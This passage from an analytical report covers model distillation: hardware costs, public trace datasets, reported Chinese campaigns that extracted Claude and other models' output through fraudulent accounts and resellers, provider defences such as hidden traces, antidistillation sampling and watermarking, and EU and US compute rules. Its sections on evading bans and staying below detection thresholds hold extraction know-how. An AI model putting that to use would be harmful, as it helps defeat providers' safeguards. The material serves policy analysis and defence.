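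Times for K3 are much less certain. The cloud company Lambda measured 298 new tokens a second on sixteen B200s. At that speed, 1,000 samples would take under six hours and 800,000 would take about six months. However, Lambda ran only 32 requests at a time, a tiny batch for a model with 896 experts. If K3 ran as efficiently as R1, it would be 2.8 times slower than R1 because it has more active parameters, and the 800,000 samples would take about a week on the same chips or a month on sixteen H200s. The actual times are probably somewhat longer, since K3 needs even larger batches than R1 to use its experts efficiently.

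### Smaller and more compressed teachers

Compressing R1 to 4 bits lets it run on very few chips. According to vLLM (2026), two GB300s can hold a DeepSeek model of this size, and in a mixed test each chip processed 3,072 tokens a second. At that rate, the 800,000 samples would take nine days if the figure counts only generated text, or four weeks if it also counts the questions. Either way, two new chips can roughly match or beat sixteen H100s. H100s can also store 4-bit weights, but they gain less because they have to convert the weights to a higher precision for the arithmetic.

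The loss of quality at 4 bits seems to be small. Entries in MLPerf's R1 test have to keep 99% of the uncompressed model's accuracy. Moonshot also avoids some of the usual loss by training K3 with compressed weights. Going below 4 bits is riskier. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* offers a version of K3 averaging 2.5 bits per weight in its compressed layers. The whole model would take about 875 GB at that precision, which would fit on eight H200s or sixteen H100s. A group would have to test whether this teacher still wrote sound traces, although an answer checker could remove many of the bad ones.

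A teacher of about 30 billion parameters needs much less hardware, and Guha and colleagues found QwQ-32B a slightly better teacher than R1. At 8 bits, QwQ-32B takes 32 GB and fits on a single H100, with room for the caches of about 50 half-finished traces. Reading the model and caches takes about 21 milliseconds per step, so memory bandwidth limits the chip to around 2,300 tokens a second.

If a real system reached half of that, one server of eight H100s could generate the 800,000 samples in six days, and a single H100 could generate 1,000 in an hour and a half. QwQ-32B uses almost as many parameters per token as R1, but each chip can hold a whole copy and run it efficiently with only a small batch. Mixture-of-experts teachers such as Qwen3-30B-A3B need less computation per token and might be faster still.

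### Reasoning traces anyone can download

A group doesn't need to run a teacher if someone has already published suitable traces. The 1,000 samples used to train s1 and the 817 used to train LIMO are public, and far larger sets were released in 2025. Hugging Face released OpenR1-Math-220k as part of an attempt to reproduce R1. Nvidia released OpenCodeReasoning for programming contests and OpenMathReasoning for mathematics.

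| Dataset | Size | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 samples | R1 and other models, with some human solutions |
| s1 and s1.1 | 1,000 samples each | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking; R1 |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 samples | R1 |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 220,000 problems, mostly with two or more traces | R1 |
| OpenCodeReasoning | about 735,000 samples | R1 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million samples | QwQ-32B |
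| OpenMathReasoning | 3.2 million long solutions | R1 and QwQ-32B |

OpenThoughts3 has about 14 billion tokens, three times as many as DeepSeek's unpublished set. Generating them with QwQ-32B would take one server at least 17 days at the rate above, but the finished text is only about a 50 GB download. The download is also unremarkable, because students and companies worldwide use the same files.

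A group that trains on published sets can only copy what the publishers included. These sets cover mostly mathematics, programming and school or university science, and their teachers date from late 2024 and early 2025. For long tasks on a computer, or for a field whose problems are sensitive, the group would probably have to write its own questions, build a way to check the answers and run its own teacher. It can also run a newer teacher on the published questions, which saves the work of collecting them.

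### What the hardware costs and how visible it is

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that in July 2026, owning an H100 cost a large cloud company $1.17 an hour and a GB200 $1.86. At the H100 rate, sixteen H100s would cost about $164,000 a year, or $820,000 over five years. A small private buyer would get worse terms. The 23 days of generation in the table would cost about $10,000, close to DeepSeek's own figure. Hyperstack's testers paid $64 an hour, or about $10,800 a week, to rent enough hardware for K3, at a discounted rate for capacity the provider can take back.

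Rented servers leave a customer record and a payment trail, and the provider can see how heavily the chips are used. Owned servers are much harder to notice. dstack's *DeepSeek R1 inference performance* lists a maximum draw of 700 watts for an H200 and tested R1 on a server with eight of them and two 350-watt processors. Together these draw up to 6.3 kilowatts, and memory, fans and networking bring the total for a server of this type to roughly 10. H100 servers draw about the same, so two of them need 20 kilowatts plus cooling, about as much as three home chargers for electric cars. Over 23 days they would use around 11 megawatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in a year.

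Two such servers fit in one or two equipment racks. They are loud and hot, but so is any small company's server room, and neither power bills nor satellite images would distinguish them. The rack of 72 GB300s is easier to find because it needs liquid cooling and well over 100 kilowatts. For the smaller set-ups, sales records are probably the best lead, but they are of limited use for chips sold before anyone began tracking them.

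## Harvesting hosted models, 2024 to 2026

The leading American models are available only as hosted services, so a group that wants to copy one has to collect its output from the developer or from someone who has already collected it. American companies and government agencies say that Chinese AI companies have done this on an enormous scale since late 2024. Their figures suggest how much text a large campaign collects and how well developers can stop one.

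### The accusations

OpenAI began complaining about distillation in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek has acknowledged only that some web pages in its pretraining data contained answers from OpenAI's models. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* says that the early allegations were rebutted, citing the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, and that they were later revived.

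In February 2026, Google reported an attack on its Gemini models involving 100,000 queries, according to the security newsletter Risky Business. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is presumably one request and Claude's response.

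Across the three campaigns, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted Claude's programming and tool use. DeepSeek collected reasoning traces, used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and had it write answers to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship.

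Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that hide who the customer is. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

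AI companies routinely distil their own models, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. The US government took Anthropic's side. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that foreign groups, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he said the campaigns let these groups release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

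Kratsios promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate, according to the security association ASIS International. The White House plan also included developing best practices and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The State Department followed with a cable naming the same three companies that Anthropic had named, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*. Commentators at Lawfare were unimpressed by the White House plan.

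On 10 June, Anthropic wrote a letter accusing Alibaba of the largest attack on Anthropic so far. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the international brand of Zhipu. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

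Anthropic published much larger figures the same month. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes new campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them, which total about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for 151 million between May and July, which overlaps with the period in the June letter. Anthropic says Alibaba used the reasoning traces to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

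The same report accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model, and the companies kept at least some of the answers for training. Another company, SenseTime, bought transcripts that resellers had recorded from Claude users.

If Anthropic is right about Alibaba, a hidden programme may already benefit from these campaigns without running one. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, so anyone who downloads a recent one may get some of Claude's skill.

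### The replies

US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, which the company released on 16 July 2026. In its first response, China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusation and said that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET published a translation of the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

The ministry replied to the joint advisory on 9 September. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry accused the United States of double standards, because some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.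 Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter.

The ministry is right that distillation happens in both directions. Nvidia and Hugging Face have both used reasoning traces from Chinese models, but their developers had published the models' weights for others to use. The ministry's reply doesn't address the false accounts, which are the main complaint. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, also treats authorisation as the key distinction.

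### How good the evidence is

Nearly all the published counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and advocates restricting chip exports to China. In its February report, Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for those restrictions because distilling at scale takes advanced chips. SCSP describes the counts as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

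Anthropic can reliably count requests to its own service, but it has more difficulty identifying who sent them. Resellers mix traffic from many customers, and as SCSP points out, using one doesn't prove that a customer is distilling. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Still, the details it gives, such as metadata that matches named staff, make it unlikely that the main attributions are all wrong.

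The joint advisory covers more American developers, but its dates for DeepSeek don't work. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. These are the release dates of the models on the list:

| Models on the agencies' list | Released | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|
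| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023, May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear, since OpenAI sold no models under these exact names | Possibly the first, if it means GPT-4o mini |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

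At least eight of the twelve on the list came out after R1, four of them in July 2025 or later. The agencies most likely included later DeepSeek versions, since the company updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 and V3.2 later that year. If so, most of the list is not evidence of how DeepSeek built the R1 it released in January 2025, or the six models distilled from it.

The entries for Moonshot also raise questions. Its list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so nobody needs to extract anything from it covertly. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, at most about six weeks before K3 came out. That's enough time for some fine-tuning, but Zhipu is the only company that Anthropic's September report describes as trying to distil Fable.

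The agencies have a better case when they call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure covers only the chip time for training V3, so it would leave out data costs whether or not DeepSeek had distilled anyone's model.

### How much the harvested text could teach

Anthropic doesn't say how long the exchanges were. One step by a coding agent might be a few hundred tokens, while a reasoning trace can be 10,000 or longer. The table uses assumed averages of 1,000 and 5,000 tokens per response and includes three published training sets for comparison.

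| Source | Exchanges or samples | Billions of tokens at 1,000 each | Billions of tokens at 5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Moonshot, reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 3.4 | 17 |
| MiniMax, reported February 2026 | 13 million | 13 | 65 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 151 | 755 |
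| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | 23 million | 23 | 115 |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 3.4 | 17 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 12 | 61 |
| s1's training set | 1,000 | 0.0047 (actual) | |
| DeepSeek's set for its six distilled models | 800,000 | 4.3 (actual) | |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | about 14 (actual) | |

Even the smallest campaign collected 150 times as many responses as s1 used, and Alibaba's campaign collected almost 190 times as many as DeepSeek used for its six student models. If most of these responses were usable, the companies had far more data than published experiments needed to teach a good base model to reason.

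But many of the exchanges were not training examples. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some to serve customers, and Zhipu used most of its three million to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help write software for its own research. An agent also needs many exchanges to finish one task. If each task took 30, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to about 5 million tasks, and DeepSeek's original 150,000 to 5,000.

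There is also much less harvested text than pretraining data. At 5,000 tokens per exchange, the text Alibaba harvested comes to about 2% of the 36 trillion tokens it used to pretrain Qwen3. So distillation can't replace pretraining for these companies, although it may well be an important part of their post-training.

There is also evidence that harvested traces can't replace a company's own reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* compared distillation with reinforcement learning on small models, using the same mathematics questions for both. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. Distillation mainly increased the number of problems a model could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. DeepSeek's R1-Zero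 shows that a strong base model can learn a lot from reinforcement learning alone.

The timing suggests that distillation isn't the main reason Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones. SCSP compares the best models from each country on an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe. Earlier campaigns could have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown more without distillation. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineering has improved and says the benchmarks can't separate that improvement from the effects of copying.

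Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation significantly improved programming, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than the companies collected. It also reports that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the training text hardly touched on those subjects. This is plausible, since mathematics traces also raised small models' GPQA scores, though apparently without teaching them new science. Anthropic's report gives no scores, so the size of these effects is unclear.

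A hosted model helps a group with few chips because the provider runs the teacher. Generating 151 billion tokens with R1 on 16 H100s would take about two years. But the group couldn't make good use of that much text anyway, because fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on it for a single pass would take more than seven weeks on the same chips. Anthropic's argument that distillation requires advanced chips therefore applies to industrial campaigns, but not to a run as small as s1's.

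### Hiding the reasoning

The main defence in use is to hide the model's reasoning traces. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let users see the final answer and a summary of the reasoning, but not the full text. Summaries give a student model the main steps to train on, but fewer of the intermediate calculations and corrections.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a small model could still learn from three commercial models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on responses to about 5,000 questions from each of two tests, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (much harder competition problems).

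| Training data for the 3B student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

Some of the jump from under 1% to over 50% on GSM8K probably came from the student learning how to lay out an answer, since five thousand examples could hardly teach arithmetic from nothing. On MATH, training on the traces added only one to five points over training on final answers.

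The same student reached about 57% on GSM8K after training on traces from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B, which anyone can download, so grade-school mathematics didn't require a closed model. The experiment shows that a small student can learn from commercial models' output, but it doesn't measure how much a frontier model could teach it about problems that open models can't solve.

Allouah and colleagues also compared full traces with summaries. The student learned less from the summaries but still improved noticeably. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found that further reinforcement learning can erase this difference. Afterward, 3-billion-parameter students trained on material based on commercial models' summaries did about as well as those trained on the full traces.

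Hiding traces prevents ordinary users from checking how the model reached its answer, so someone who gets a wrong result from a long calculation may not be able to tell where it went wrong. Summaries can, however, keep passwords and other private information in the traces from leaking. Anthropic has also stopped new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning, which limits how developers can build software on the model.

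A provider could go further and shorten the answers too, but this would hurt customers at least as much as copiers. For example, a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step of it, and those same steps are needed to train a student model.

### Making outputs teach badly

Providers can also change the text so that people can still use it but a student model learns little from it. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. The provider runs a small stand-in for the copier's student, estimates how much each possible next token would help it learn, and makes the most helpful tokens less likely.

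Allouah and colleagues express this as a general rule:

released probability ∝ teacher's probability × e^(−λv),

where v is the token's value for training and λ sets the strength of the defence. Antidistillation sampling estimates v from the stand-in's gradients, which takes a lot of computation. Their own method, Product-of-Experts, replaces v with the difference between the logarithms of the teacher's and the stand-in's probabilities. The rule then becomes

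released probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1−γ) × (stand-in's probability)^γ,

where γ again sets the strength.

Suppose the teacher gives a clever next step a probability of 80% and a vague one 20%, while the stand-in gives them 10% and 90%. With γ at 0.65, the teacher's probability for the clever step falls to about 28%. This makes the text less instructive for the student, but the user is also more likely to get the vague step.

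Allouah and colleagues tried both methods on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B and measured what the 3-billion-parameter Llama student learned. They trained one version of the student on all the traces equally and another with more weight on the traces that helped it most.

| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, useful traces weighted | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
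| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3× |

Antidistillation sampling looks effective against the simpler student, which lost 23 points on GSM8K. Weighting the traces recovered most of that loss, leaving the student only five points below what it would have scored with no defence. The teacher also lost five points. Allouah and colleagues call their results a lower limit on what a copier could recover, because their student didn't ask new questions or rewrite the text.

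Further training weakens the defence too. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. The 0.5-billion-parameter students all did worse straight after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on text from the two lower strengths had almost caught up with a student trained on normal text and did better than one that had skipped distillation. The damage lasted at the highest strength, but that setting made the teacher nearly useless.

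These methods also need careful tuning. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter stand-in with a 1.5-billion-parameter one and kept antidistillation sampling at the same strength, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply to 21%. Weakening the defence restored the accuracy. Even at normal settings, some of the altered traces contained repeated or irrelevant words. Product-of-Experts produced more readable reasoning.

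Another method rewrites the reasoning traces after the model has finished. Its developers reported that the teacher's accuracy rose slightly while a student's fell from 57.7% to 8.6%. Allouah and colleagues found that the median trace in the published training set had shrunk from 240 words to two. Students learned little from the set mainly because it contained hardly any reasoning, which also meant that users would have little to read.

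The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering responses only for suspected copiers, because no provider would want to make its model slower and less accurate for everyone. A customer wrongly suspected of copying might still get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies say that Chinese companies already check the quality of the responses they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

### Spotting unusual traffic

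A single request from a copier can look just like one from a student or a programmer, so providers look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts. The agencies suggest watching for accounts with far more usage than expected for their subscriptions, new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits, and traffic on the scale of a large business. Anthropic uses account and payment data along with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise extraction attempts. When it can link accounts to one organisation, it acts against them all at once.

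Simple limits on each account wouldn't be enough. Anthropic says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. That averages fewer than six requests a day per account, which is less than many ordinary users send.

Anthropic hasn't published how many campaigns its systems miss or how many innocent customers they flag. Judging by the totals, bans seem to have had little lasting effect. In February, Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and in July it counted 80 times as many in two weeks. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. But when Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second.

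Refusing requests in dangerous fields seems to work better. Anthropic says Zhipu wanted to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which it considered less well protected. Refusals can also block security researchers with legitimate questions.

Anthropic can also ask customers whose activity looks suspicious to verify their identity, and it has tightened checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts. These checks delay legitimate users and require them to give the company more personal data. Anthropic and the agencies also want companies to share information, because a copier can spread its requests across several providers.

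None of this stops a company from buying conversations other people have already had with a model. Martindale (2026) argues in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but purchases from third parties are much harder to deal with. The buyer never contacts the provider, and the original users may not know that anyone recorded them.

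### Recognising a copy afterwards

A provider can also try to prove that someone has trained a model on its output. One way is to watermark the text by making a secret set of tokens slightly more likely. A student model trained on enough of this text may learn the same bias, and the provider can test for it.

For example, suppose the secret set should make up half of all tokens in ordinary text. In 10,000 tokens, the expected count is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50 if the tokens are treated as independent. If a suspect model used tokens from the set 5,200 times, the count would be four standard deviations above expected, which would be very hard to explain by luck.

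Allouah and colleagues cite research on such fingerprints but didn't test any. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* warns that methods relying on subtle patterns in text often fail once someone rephrases it. Mixing text from several teachers would presumably also weaken the signal. A weak watermark should affect ordinary users little, but detecting it takes more text.

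Fingerprints are most useful against companies that sell or publish their models, because the provider can test those models and perhaps sue. A hidden programme wouldn't let anyone test its student model. Even if an inspector found the model later, the fingerprint would prove the copying only after it had succeeded.

### A request for a thousand examples

The campaigns that Anthropic caught were large and lasted for weeks or months. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day, enough to collect s1's 1,000 examples in about 30 seconds. Spread over a few days, those 1,000 requests could come from one busy customer. They wouldn't trigger an alarm set for business-scale traffic, and there would be no network of accounts to uncover.

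Researchers routinely collect this much text. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to explain the answers to 2,674 questions and obtained 2,408 usable summaries of the reasoning. It used the ordinary programming interface and made no more than two attempts per question. Muennighoff and colleagues collected far more from Google's model for s1.

A small request like this gives a hidden programme much less data than Alibaba's millions of exchanges. It could be enough to teach mathematics to a well-prepared student model, but web agents and weaker base models need more data or repeated help from the teacher model, which would give the provider more chances to notice the programme. Providers can also refuse dangerous requests however few there are, so a programme would face more resistance if it asked for a thousand worked examples of cyberattacks than if it asked for a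 thousand proofs. The provider would probably have no reason to investigate a programme that asked only for mathematics or ordinary programming.

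## Two laws that tried to count distilled models: New York and the European Union

New York, California and the European Union all use training computation to decide which AI developers have special duties, such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. None of them caps computation, but distillation causes the same problem for their thresholds as it would for a cap, because a distilled model owes most of its ability to computation that someone else used to train its teacher. In 2025, New York's legislature and the European Commission both wrote rules for this case. New York dropped its rule within months, and the Commission decided not to count the teacher's training.

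### New York's $5 million clause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. The bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

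Fine-tuning on a teacher's text clearly fits that definition. On-policy distillation is harder to classify, because many developers implement it as a form of reinforcement learning. A student as large as its teacher would fall outside the definition. A student of a student would apparently fall outside it too, because the teacher itself had to meet the 10²⁶ threshold.

The $5 million floor was also very high. It counted only the compute for the final training run, at average US cloud prices, and excluded the cost of generating the traces. At $2 per H100-hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million hours, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. That is roughly the compute Alibaba needed to pretrain Qwen2.5-32B. By the same arithmetic, Mistral's 14-billion-parameter pruned model cost at most $560,000, and s1 cost $14.

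The Act's duties also applied only to large developers, which had to have spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) wrongly lists the $5 million as one of the tests for a large developer. A company that only distilled models would have needed about twenty $5 million runs to qualify. The clause would mainly have stopped a big lab from avoiding its duties by releasing only a distilled version of its best model, and would rarely have applied to an outsider who copied that model.

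### The repeal

Hochul signed the Act after legislators agreed to amend it. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53. Legislators won back some stricter rules, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but not the distillation clause. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues note in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* that some safety advocates thought the changes weakened the Act considerably.

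The amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It replaced the whole article and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. The original Act was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it was signed, so the distillation clause was nominally in force for eight days.

No one seems to have given a reason for dropping the distillation clause. The governor's memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, describes the changes as clarifications. Neither the memo nor the legislative findings in the amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), mention distillation. The general argument for the changes was consistency with California, and Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed that as a way to reduce the patchwork of state rules. The clause was probably dropped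 because California's law had nothing like it, rather than because anyone had found a fault in it.

Under the amended Act, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. If a lab used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, its model would cross the threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, has the same wording. Neither law counts the computation used to train a teacher model.

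It is less clear whether the Act covers a group that downloads and fine-tunes a frontier model. Counting the original training run might put the resulting model above 10²⁶ operations, but the Act defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so a group that fine-tunes for a day doesn't seem to qualify. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) still advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. Companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are outside the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

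The amendment also replaced the $100 million spending test with a revenue test. The heaviest duties now apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. City & State points out that the spending test would have covered companies with large investments but little revenue, as well as Chinese developers, whose revenues are generally lower.

California's legislature acknowledged part of this gap when it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and might then need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. New York's new oversight office can write its own rules. It could presumably ask large developers to report what they distil, but it probably could not extend the Act to companies outside the definition.

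### What the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the Union. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July 2025, explain how to count computation for two thresholds:

- **10²³ FLOP.** A model above this level that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation.
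- **10²⁵ FLOP.** The Act presumes that a model above this level poses systemic risk. Its provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The guidelines aren't binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed 10²² as the lower threshold. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its reference models were research projects the Act wasn't meant to cover. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the final figures. The Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ threshold as technology changes.

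For the lower threshold, only computation that directly updates the model's parameters counts. The higher one uses a broader, cumulative total:

| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Training the weights that the model starts from | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
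| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models | No |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | No |

The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. It gives no reason for leaving out the teacher model, which the draft hadn't mentioned.

These rules treat similar models differently. A small model pruned from a large one must count the large model's computation because it starts from the same weights, but a new student trained on the large model's text doesn't have to. A developer could also exclude the computation used to generate traces from its total by publishing them. That would rarely matter, because a teacher with 37 billion active parameters would have to generate about 135 trillion tokens to use 10²⁵ FLOP, over 30,000 times as many as in DeepSeek's set.

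A developer that collects private data from a closed model doesn't know the teacher's size or how many samples someone else discarded. The draft acknowledged this and allowed reasonable estimates. The final guidelines accept any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, though for a closed teacher the estimate would be largely guesswork.

The guidelines also determine who is responsible for a distilled model. When a provider develops its own model further, including by distillation, the Commission generally treats the result as part of the same model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets this to mean that smaller versions are covered whenever the larger one is. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of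 the original training compute. Like New York's original clause, the EU's rules therefore apply more to a lab's own small models than to copies made by outsiders.

### One model under every rule

DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B shows how the rules work in practice. The computation behind it has four parts:

| Part | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's pretraining of Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek's training of the teacher | about 4 × 10²⁴ |
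| Generating the 800,000 samples | 3 × 10²⁰ for the text DeepSeek kept, at most 7 × 10²¹ with discards |
| Fine-tuning the student | 1.7 × 10²¹ |

The teacher's figure is a rough estimate that assumes the chips ran at 40% of their peak. DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3 corresponds to about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, and R1 and R1-Zero added another 147,000.

| Rule | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
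| New York, December 2025 | The teacher's computation and cost, then the cost of the student's final run | Not a frontier model: the teacher is far below 10²⁶ FLOP, and the run cost about $2,400 |
| New York as amended, and California | Original training and later fine-tuning: 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Not a frontier model: under 4% of 10²⁶ |
| EU, 10²³ FLOP | Parameter updates, including Alibaba's: 3.5 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose: 35 times the threshold |
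| EU, one-third rule | DeepSeek's fine-tuning: 1.7 × 10²¹ | DeepSeek doesn't become a provider: about 700 times too little |
| EU, 10²⁵ FLOP | Base model, private samples and fine-tuning: 3.5 × 10²⁴ | No presumption of systemic risk: about a third of the threshold |

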